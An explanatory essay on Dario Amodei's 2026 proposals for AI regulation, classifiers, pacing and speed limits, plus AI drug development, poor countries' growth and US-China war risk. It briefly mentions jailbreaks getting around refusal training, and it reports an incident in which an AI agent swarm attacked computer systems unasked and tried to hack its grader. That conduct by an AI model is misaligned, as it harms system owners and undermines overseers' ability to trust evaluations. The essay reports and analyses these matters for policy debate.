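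He also feared a backlash if developers had to run pointless tests, because safety laws in general would look foolish and the next one would be harder to pass. He thinks something like this happened after 2023, when some of the loudest people worried about AI demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By 2025, politicians were talking mostly about AI's opportunities. He added that regulation burdens people who don't believe in the danger and may turn out to be right.

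Amodei never said how much evidence would be enough, which is a weakness in this plan. Evidence from an actual attack would come too late, so he has to rely on tests of what models can do. According to Amodei, Anthropic's tests by mid-2025 suggested that its models might double or triple a person's chance of success in several areas relevant to making a biological weapon. He believed models were nearing the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process.

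Anthropic found this evidence strong enough to add classifiers to its own models in 2025. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the time for a law on biological weapons "may be approaching soon", but in February he was still waiting for clearer evidence of the same kind.

Amodei took one counterargument seriously, which is that few people want to cause a plague, and those who do may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, even with an AI's help. He thought this was poor protection, because one person with both the motive and the patience would be enough.

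### What the transparency laws require

Anthropic supported three state transparency laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

The California law took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

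New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois adds yearly outside audits.

These laws don't require a model to reach a set level of safety. A developer in California can write an undemanding plan and follow it fully. It can also drop a safeguard if it publishes and explains the change. Amodei wanted the laws mainly to provide evidence for stricter ones, which they can do only if developers test thoroughly and report honestly.

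### Why classifiers might need a law

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with biological weapons, but determined users can sometimes get around this training with cleverly written requests, known as jailbreaks. A classifier is a separate system that adds a second layer of protection. Amodei says Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop the step-by-step advice an attacker would need over weeks or months, so tricking the model into revealing one fact, such as the genetic sequence of a virus, does not really defeat them.

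In some Anthropic models, classifiers make up close to 5% of the total cost of running the model. A few other companies use them too, but when Amodei wrote in January, nothing required any company to keep them. He worried about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would do better by dropping its classifiers, whatever the others did, although all would be better off if they all kept them.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each spend $1 billion a year on running their models, so classifiers cost each of them $50 million. Suppose too that whenever one company drops its classifiers, the added risk of an attack costs both companies an average of $30 million a year in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency restrictions. Apart from the 5%, these figures are invented. The yearly costs would be:

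| | B keeps its classifiers | B drops its classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its classifiers** | A: $50 million; B: $50 million | A: $80 million; B: $30 million |
| **A drops its classifiers** | A: $30 million; B: $80 million | A: $60 million; B: $60 million |

A saves $20 million by dropping its classifiers, whether B keeps its own (A's costs fall from $50 million to $30 million) or drops them (from $80 million to $60 million). B faces the same choice, so both drop their classifiers and pay $60 million each, when they could have paid $50 million each by keeping them. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which would be far larger.

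A law could change the outcome if dropping the classifiers would then cost a company more than $20 million. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. A $1 million penalty, like California's, would make almost no difference unless the state could count many violations.

The dilemma would disappear if classifiers cost 2% of running costs instead of 5%. Each company would then spend $20 million to avoid a $30 million loss, so it would keep them without any law. Amodei says that Anthropic is working to make classifiers more efficient and that companies might share such advances. Lawsuits could have a similar effect by making an attack more expensive for the company whose model helped. But no company could pay for an epidemic that killed millions of people, so even under strict liability the company would bear only part of the cost.

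Anthropic and some of its rivals have kept their classifiers voluntarily, which suggests that reputation or conviction matters to them. Amodei presented the dilemma as a danger that might grow over time. The temptation to drop the classifiers may also be larger than his 5% figure implies, because a delayed launch could easily cost a company more than the classifiers themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.

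### Rules for a world full of AI systems

A classifier law works best while only a few companies can build dangerous models. Patel asked what would happen once many people could build them. Amodei doubts that AI systems would keep one another in check, as rival people and institutions do. AI companies use similar training methods, so their systems may go wrong in the same way at the same time, and many systems may derive from a handful of underlying models. Even a few hostile systems might do terrible damage if attacking is much easier than defending.

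Suppose five AI systems each have a 10% chance of turning hostile. If their failures are independent, all five will turn hostile only once in 100,000 cases, so there will almost always be a friendly system to resist the others. If all five share the same flaw, the chance could be as high as one in ten. More varied training methods would reduce that risk, but they would not help if a single hostile system could do irreparable harm, because the chance that at least one of five independent systems turns hostile is about 41%.

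Amodei told Patel that the world would eventually need a way to govern people, AI systems and companies made up of both, while preserving human freedom. He thought societies could work one out over a century, making mistakes along the way, much as they got used to explosives and video cameras, but he worried that AI was moving too fast for that. Patel objected that if attack is really so much easier than defense, checks and balances between human beings should fail even without AI. Amodei replied that the answer was hard to know in advance, but that governments might have to work together, and people might have to consult AI systems about how to build societies that could defend themselves.

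The new form of governance would probably include an AI system that monitors for bioterrorism and for attempts to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, which existing organisms might be unable to break down. He said the system would have to protect civil liberties but didn't explain how. This is hard because a system that can detect one person planning a plague has to monitor many innocent people. Amodei warned in January that overreacting to AI terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. In June he suggested one relevant limit, which is to stop government agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and analyzing it in bulk.

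He also considered having legislators write some of an AI's values. Patel asked who should decide what goes into Claude's "constitution", the written principles Anthropic trains it on. Amodei described three influences on the document. Anthropic revises it when a model behaves badly, outsiders can compare it with other companies' versions, and the public can have a say, as in an earlier experiment where Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project polled people about what it should contain.

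He then raised the idea of a law requiring every AI constitution to open with the same special section, which would take precedence over anything a company added. He immediately rejected this as too rigid, given how slowly legislatures work, though he thought there might be a milder version. Another weakness of such a law is that officials could easily check a constitution for the required words but would learn little about whether the model followed them. Finding that out would require testing the model, which Amodei proposed in June.

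### Mythos and the June essay

The evidence did arrive during 2026, as Amodei had forecast it might, but it concerned a different danger, cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and restricted access to it because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and shown that AI could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow.

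In January, Amodei ranked biology well above hacking as a risk, partly because a cyberattack is less likely to kill people. That is a reason to think biological attacks would be worse, but it doesn't imply that AI would become dangerous in biology first. An AI can practice hacking and do real harm with it using only computers, while someone who wants to release a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory time.

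After Mythos, he wanted to "go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass inspection before carrying passengers. Under his proposal, a government agency or a licensed private body would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. He also asked for safeguards against political favoritism, prompt reporting of incidents, and strong security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) presented the plan as a call for President Trump's executive order on AI to go further.

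This was broader than the plan he had described to Patel four months earlier. Only one of the four dangers had clearly appeared, so a strict reading of his February position would have led to a law on hacking alone. He could defend the change by arguing that governments find out whether a danger exists by testing for it, and that testing costs developers much less than a ban.

The June list doesn't include his February example, a law requiring classifiers. But a company whose model failed the biology test would probably have to add classifiers or something equally effective before it could release the model. This may be better than requiring classifiers directly, since the law wouldn't have to prescribe a technique that could soon be out of date.

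Amodei wrote that governments might need much more aggressive rules if the most powerful AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, but in June he thought it was too early to write them.

### Asking the industry to slow down

In January, Amodei dismissed any substantial slowdown as untenable, but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

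He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

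He still thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Studying the models of that time to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of studying this misbehavior could greatly reduce the risk.

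Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support.

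In January, Amodei already hoped that democracies would use part of their lead over authoritarian countries to build AI more carefully, so the September essay was less of a reversal than it looks. What changed was his sense of urgency. He still opposes a full pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November.

### The November principles

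The November essay outlines a federal law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in some detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
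- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- Further rules would moderate the pace of AI progress across the whole industry.

The blocking power is now broader than it was in June and would apply to the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. This follows from his worry about self-improvement, since a company can use a model to build a stronger one without selling either. He also changed his mind about whether states could go further than a national standard. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

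Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A fixed wait has more effect as AI development speeds up. If a company takes four months to build each model, a 90-day wait before starting the next would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would reduce the company's output from twelve generations of models a year to three. These figures overstate the effect, because the company could continue its research with older models during the wait. It might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much stronger model. The law would need a good measure of capability, and most of the people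 best placed to design one work for the companies the law would restrain.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. Amodei called it an experiment and said the company might extend it. The same calculation with a two-week wait gives eight generations a year. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He described this delay as a substantial sacrifice when the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". With competitors that close, a company that waited 90 days alone after every new model could soon lose its lead, which probably explains much of the difference between what he recommends and what Anthropic does.

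### Is he moving too slowly?

Some of Amodei's critics think his proposals still fall far short of what the danger requires. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, agrees with him about state laws and about keeping companies liable for harm they cause. But he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good choices can make AI's risks very small. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices push its competitors to adopt them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build superintelligence faster, and that its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate".

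Amodei answers that other companies and authoritarian states would build powerful AI anyway, so Anthropic does more good by taking part and setting an example. He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in it. This is believable, and his November essay mentions a White House accord that recommended steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. But his argument depends on such gains outweighing the extra speed that Anthropic adds to the race, and nobody has measured whether they do.

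The events of 2026 also give some support to those who thought his February position too cautious. In June, four months after advising governments to begin with transparency, he complained that their early actions were at least a year behind the technology. He can fairly say that a binding law written in February might have focused on biology and missed hacking. But he could have asked then for a general duty to test models, since tests can cover several dangers without anyone guessing which will come first.

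Amodei's choice of which rules to support is partly political. He wrote in June that transparency laws, export controls and data collection were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Choosing bills by what seems possible is reasonable, but it makes his public proposals a poor guide to how much regulation he thinks AI needs, and gives critics some reason to find him evasive.

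### Are the rules aimed at the right thing?

Another objection is that Amodei's rules focus too heavily on the developers of the largest models. A compute threshold keeps the burden off startups, but like the one in the July FRONTIER Act, it can miss dangerous models as training requires less compute. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold or replace it with one based on what a model can do.

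Some dangers may also be easier to control outside AI companies. A person who wants to make a virus may need to order genetic material, and Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A law requiring suppliers to screen orders would make an attack harder whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old one or no AI at all. Amodei supports such a law but says it can't replace safeguards on AI. He is probably right, since attackers might find a way around either. Still, mandatory screening would have met his February standard better than most AI rules, because the weakness was well documented and the remedy is narrow.

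### Would the rules protect Anthropic?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025, and he repeated the charge about the November plan, according to the December 2026 Axios article *AI leaders beg*. In a related challenge in September, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

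An AI company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has done so to a small extent. But like a company that keeps its classifiers while its rival drops them, it bears the full burden and gets only part of the safety. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they could violate antitrust law. Amodei adds that the public would still be at risk if even one company refused to take part.

Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants governments to regulate AI but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei gave them some grounds for suspicion when he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would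 let frontier companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since his own company arguably had the largest advantage to preserve.

Amodei's motives are hard to judge, but the likely effects of his rules are easier to assess. A company seeking protection from competitors would normally want rules that burden small rivals, override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei supported exemptions for smaller developers, and in his November essay he opposed broad preemption of state laws and said that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from liability. A waiting period would first restrain whichever company was ahead, which could help its competitors catch up. An industry-wide limit on pace is more suspect, because it could keep the current leaders ahead.

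The greater danger of regulatory capture may lie in the details of the tests. Officials will have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk, and private evaluators may depend on AI companies for access and perhaps future business. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Without that expertise, a regulator with the power to block a model would have to rely on the developer's account of whether it was safe.

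## Could drug approval and poverty keep AI's benefits from people?

Amodei told Patel that two other obstacles worried him more than chatbot laws. He thinks AI will find new drugs so quickly that the approval process "will get jammed up". He said "the bigger worry" is that people in poor countries may not get a cure even when one exists, because markets there often work badly.

### The path to an approved drug

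After testing a drug in cells and animals, an American company asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. Trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts them on hold. They usually have three phases, and after the last one the company applies to sell the drug. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average times for drugs that succeeded between 2011 and 2020:

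| Stage | Main question | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and how does the body handle it? | 2.3 |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | 3.6 |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large group of patients? | 3.3 |
| Review | Does the evidence justify approval? | 1.3 |

That adds up to ten and a half years. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, regulators approve only about 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase I.

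In his June essay, Amodei says drug approval usually takes seven to eight years and attributes part of that time to pessimism about new drugs. Regulators require many stages of testing because candidate drugs often fail, and those that work often have serious side effects. He expects AI to produce many more candidates that are safer and more effective, including some for currently untreatable diseases. The existing rules, written for weaker drugs, would then delay these better ones.

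### Are AI's candidates better so far?

AI seems to have improved drugs' success rate in early trials but not yet in later ones. Most of the published figures come from a single 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of companies built around AI. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 of these companies' molecules had completed phase I by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded. The historical success rate for phase I is 40–65%. In phase II, about 40% of an even smaller group succeeded, which is close to the usual rate.

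*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule itself, and AI is good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen biological target helps patients, and AI has not made the answer much easier to predict.

Even the phase I advantage may be partly an illusion. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* note that most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves.

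If the advantage is real and later success rates stay the same, raising phase I success from 52.5%, the middle of the historical range, to the 87.5% in that small sample would raise the share of drugs reaching approval from 7.9% to about 13%. Roughly seven in eight would still fail, and more of them would fail in the larger, costlier later trials. The approval system would have more work without getting the clearly effective drugs Amodei expects.

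Some AI-designed drugs look promising. Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, improved lung function in a phase II trial of 71 patients in China, and higher doses worked better. Developers have dropped others, such as DSP-1181, which did not continue past phase I despite good safety results, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. These drugs came from much weaker AI than Amodei is predicting, so the results don't refute him, but they give regulators little reason to relax their standards yet.

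### Would applications pile up?

The FDA approved 53 novel drugs in 2025, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. Suppose, in round numbers, that the agency receives 60 applications a year and can decide all of them, and that AI then doubles the number of applications to 120 a year. After five years, 300 applications would be waiting, and a company that applied then would wait five years for its review to begin. If the agency raised its capacity to 90 a year when applications doubled, the backlog after five years would be 150 and the wait 20 months.

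A real surge in applications would take longer to reach the reviewers. At the historical pace, a drug that entered phase I in 2028 would come up for final review in 2037. The FDA would know about the surge in advance, and more applications should bring in more of the company fees that help pay for reviewers. A backlog could form much sooner if AI also shortened the trials, as Amodei hopes.

The FDA had less spare capacity in 2025 than its record of approvals suggests. The FDA Group reports that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines even though thousands of staff had left, but that covers only drugs that won approval. The share of missed deadlines rose from an average of 4% to 11% in the third quarter, according to an RBC Capital Markets analysis described in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Earlier that year, the maker of a drug for a dangerous genetic disorder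 said the FDA would miss its deadline because of "heavy workload and limited resources", according to Axios' *DOGE cuts cause FDA to delay decision on hereditary disease drug* (2025).

### Where the years go

If the FDA approved every successful drug on the day the application arrived, the average time to approval would fall only from 10.5 years to 9.2. Trials take up the rest, in large part because patients are hard to find. Applied Clinical Trials' *AI Moves Patient Recruitment from Trial Bottleneck to Competitive Edge* (2026) reports that 80–85% of trials miss their enrollment timelines and that nearly 30% of trial sites recruit nobody.

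In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo responds to Amodei's suggestion in the interview that trials might shorten to one year. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in February 2026, she says researchers have good ways to test osteoporosis drugs before human trials, but the trials cost so much that companies hesitate to invest. She also argues that AI needs data from early human trials to design better drugs, so slow trials also slow AI's progress in drug design.

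Amodei replies, with good reason, that better drugs need smaller trials. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group of a trial is about 16 divided by the square of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much patients vary). Doubling the effect from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the number needed in each group from about 400 to about 100.

Trials can also produce answers quickly when a treatment has a large effect. Pfizer and BioNTech's covid vaccine went from its first human trial to emergency authorization in the United States in under eight months. The main trial had more than 40,000 volunteers, but its final result depended on 170 infections, 162 of them among people given a placebo.

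That worked because covid was spreading fast. A drug that prevents fractures or slows dementia can't be shown to work in a few months, however well AI designed it, because untreated patients first have to break bones or get worse. Small trials also reveal less about safety. If 100 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as about 3%.

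Regulation and waiting are hard to separate, though, since regulators decide what companies have to wait for. The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* finds that such drugs complete their trials about three years faster, a difference more than twice as long as the whole final review. These drugs differ from others in many ways, so the rule doesn't explain all of the difference. Still, Amodei's complaint about regulation looks stronger than his image of a jammed pipeline, because gathering the evidence the FDA requires probably delays treatment more than the agency's review of it does.

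### The reforms he wants

Most of the reforms Amodei proposed in June would change that evidence:

- AI models would predict whether a drug is toxic and how it moves through the body. They could replace some animal tests and let trials try fewer doses.
- Synthetic control groups would use data from elsewhere in place of some of the untreated patients in a trial. A trial with 200 treated and 200 untreated patients might then need only half as many recruits.
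- Surrogate endpoints are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, such as bone density for fractures. Amodei thinks they matter especially for aging and for brain diseases such as Alzheimer's.

He wants agencies to decide now what proof they would need before accepting such methods, so that they can adopt the methods as soon as they work. That request is modest and sensible. He also wants a faster route for treatments that unexpectedly work very well, which is riskier.

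Surrogate endpoints have misled doctors before. In the late 1980s, researchers tested drugs that many doctors gave to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. More than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers doubted that it helped patients. The drug's maker abandoned it in 2024. AI may find better surrogates, but researchers will have to follow patients for years to check them.

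Animal tests have also failed to predict drugs' effects in people. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) describes a 2006 trial in which all six volunteers given an antibody called TGN1412 had life-threatening immune reactions, though monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times higher. The FDA uses the case to argue for methods based on human biology. The case is also a reason to be careful with any prediction, including an AI's, that hasn't been checked in people.

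### What the FDA has done

The FDA had started on parts of this list before Amodei published it. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace some animal tests with other methods, including AI models of toxicity. That December it released guidance that reduces or eliminates six-month primate studies for many antibody drugs. It also approved its first AI drug development tool, which helps researchers assess liver biopsies in trials.

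A broader program, Operation TrialBlazer, followed in June 2026. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) describes draft guidance on using computer models to choose the first human dose. Another draft puts more emphasis on approval based on one strong trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. The FDA may accept comparison patients from outside the trial when, for example, a disease is rare or severe, which is close to Amodei's synthetic controls. The law firm notes that many drugs had already won approval with one main trial, so the new wording may change less than it seems to.

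The agency's pilot on AI in early-phase trials is less advanced. FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), published in April, suggests that AI could help recruit patients, adjust doses, watch for side effects and decide sooner whether a drug should move to phase II. But it is mostly questions, including how to measure whether AI saves any time. Al-Faruque (2026) reported on 1 July, in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, that companies and academics had asked for clearer goals.

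Two related trials, by AstraZeneca and Amgen, send data to the FDA as it comes in. Schell wrote in November, in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, that it was not yet clear whether this would shorten development by much.

In September the FDA opened a separate pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions to start the first human trials sooner. FDA (2026) says that these trials can take up to two years in the United States and finish much faster in China and Australia. If so, some of the American delay must be avoidable, because drugs act on the body at the same speed in every country.

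### Cures that don't reach the poor

Faster approval doesn't help people who can't afford the drug. Amodei mentioned a patient in rural Mississippi who might miss out on a new cure, but he thinks the problem is much larger in poor countries. In rich countries, he expects good products to get past most regulatory obstacles because so much money is at stake. That incentive is weak where patients have little money.

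The history of HIV treatment supports him. By 1996, combinations of drugs could keep patients alive, but they cost more than $10,000 a year. The Indian company Cipla offered a version for about $350 a year in 2001. Millions of Africans died between 1996 and 2003, when large-scale American aid began.

The delay can be much shorter when companies and donors plan ahead. Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, won American approval in June 2025 at a list price of about $28,000 a year. Its maker, Gilead, has licensed other manufacturers to supply 120 poorer countries, where they plan to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027. Someone had to negotiate the licenses and find the money, and neither step required AI to invent anything.

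Amodei said Anthropic was working with philanthropists and with groups that deliver medicine in sub-Saharan Africa, India and Latin America, because he didn't expect the benefits to arrive there on their own. Later in February 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with Rwanda on the use of AI in health, education and government. The agreement's health aims include eliminating cervical cancer and reducing deaths from malaria and childbirth.

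AI itself is also spreading unevenly. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that a country with 1% higher income per person tended to use Claude about 0.7% more per person. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in richer countries and 14% in poorer ones used generative AI in the second half of 2025.

### Growth without cheap labor

Patel raised the deeper problem of how poor countries will earn a living. He said those that catch up with richer countries do so because foreign capital and know-how can make their underused workers productive. South Korea and China grew partly this way. If labor is no longer scarce, investors have less reason to come.

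Suppose, using invented figures, that a company pays $25 an hour for customer support in the United States and $4 in the Philippines, so moving the work saves $21 an hour. If AI can do it for $1 an hour, Filipino workers could accept half their current wages and still lose the job. Office work would probably go first, since powerful AI as Amodei defines it has no body. Garment factories might still want cheap labor until robots also became cheap. Poor countries would also benefit, because expert advice would cost far less in places with few doctors or engineers.

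Amodei agreed that philanthropy should play a part, but said growth is stronger when it comes from within a country. He suggested helping AI-driven drug companies start in the developing world, where local people could found them and supervise the AI for as long as humans still have a role.

This would be difficult, because AI makes discovery cheaper but the expensive trials remain. Poor countries might do better by running trials. Many have large numbers of patients with diseases that drug companies struggle to study elsewhere, and Australia's success suggests an efficient system can attract business. These countries would need well-equipped hospitals, regulators that other countries trust, and protection for patients who might join a trial only because they had no other treatment.

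Amodei was also enthusiastic about putting data centers in Africa, as long as China did not own them. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-center capacity. In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced plans to install about 12,000 advanced Nvidia chips across the continent over several years, while a single large American site can hold more than 100,000.

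Electricity is a serious constraint, since about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have none. A data center could compete with them for power or be the reliable customer that persuades an investor to build a new power plant.

Amodei's condition about ownership can be hard to apply. Senegal opened a national data center in 2021 with a Chinese loan and equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The Senegalese government owns the center, so it seems to meet his condition, though China may have some influence over it. If he wants African governments to refuse such offers, the United States and its allies will have to make better ones.

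Data centers are also a weak replacement for factories because they employ few people once construction ends, so the host country has to earn its share through taxes, electricity sales or part-ownership. Oil-producing countries face a similar problem, and in several of them the money has mostly enriched the rulers.

Amodei told Patel that powerful AI would make growth easy but that distributing the benefits would be hard. In June he suggested that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments could pay people a basic income, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. The United States could do this because many of those companies and their shareholders are American. Kenya could lose jobs to the same companies but would have far less of their profit to tax. Unless rich countries share their tax revenue, Kenyan workers would depend on philanthropy, which Amodei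 hoped would play only a supporting role.

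## Would two countries with powerful AI be more likely to fight?

Amodei would welcome new data centers in Africa but not in China. When Patel asked why China and the United States shouldn't both have powerful AI, Amodei gave two reasons to fear a war between them. If AI makes attack much easier than defense, either country could easily destroy the other. He compared this to the nuclear standoff, "but more dangerous". The two countries might also disagree about whose AI would win. If each side thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, he said, at least one is wrong, but a fight becomes much more likely.

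Amodei contrasted powerful AI with nuclear weapons, which he thinks have kept the peace through deterrence. He also feared that a Chinese government with powerful AI would oppress its own people, even if it never fought the United States.

### When a deal is possible

Both sides lose something in any war, so they could usually do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the outcome the war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. In his simplest example, two countries dispute $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it all, and the war costs each country $20. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each country, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

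The room for a deal shrinks when the two sides disagree about their chances. If the prize is worth 1, a peaceful split exists only when:

A's estimate of its chances + B's estimate of its chances ≤ 1 + A's war costs + B's war costs

In Amodei's example, the estimates add up to 1.8. If each side would lose 0.1 from fighting, the limit is 1.2 and no split can satisfy both. If each would lose 0.5, the limit is 2.0 and they can make a deal, even though they are just as overconfident.

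| War cost to each side | Least each side would accept | Total demanded | Is a peaceful split possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only an even one |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |

A full nuclear war would do each side more harm than victory could make up for. Two leaders could both be certain of winning and still prefer peace, so nuclear deterrence doesn't require them to agree on who would win. Amodei's contrast between nuclear weapons and AI therefore holds only if leaders expect an AI war to do their own side little damage, as well as expecting to win it.

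They might be. Amodei mentioned that a country could reach a point where every enemy computer system was "transparent" to it. Its leader might then hope to disable the other side's forces without losing a city. Losses in the model are also relative to the prize, so a terrible war can look worthwhile to someone who believes the winner will shape the whole future. Amodei's own warnings about the stakes could have this effect if leaders in both countries believed them.

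But a victory with few losses is hard to reconcile with his other fear, that either side could destroy everything. If both could do that, the prospect of destruction would restrain even overconfident leaders, unless a surprise attack could prevent the victim from hitting back.

### How both sides could expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey is usually credited with the idea that overconfidence on both sides causes war. He wrote in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete, because two sensible governments that disagree should suspect that each knows something the other doesn't, and they could avoid a war by sharing what they know.

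His explanation is that governments have good reasons to hide what they know, or to lie about it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and explaining its war plan would have helped them defeat it. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

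AI could make it even harder for rival countries to judge each other's military strength. A government can parade missiles, but it can't easily show a rival what its best model would do in a war. If it demonstrates an attack on a particular computer system, the rival can fix the flaw. The rival can learn something about commercial models from published test scores, but very little about secret military ones.

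Some theorists doubt that overconfidence on both sides can cause a war between rational governments. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate their case with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Alice likes her chances with a 4 until she realizes that Bob would agree to play only if he also had at least a 4. She could then tie at best, so she should refuse. Bob reasons the same way, so neither will play with a 4, and the same argument then rules out a 5. With a 6 they could only tie and pay the fee, so they never play. Similarly, a country should lower its estimate of its chances when it sees that its rival is willing to fight.

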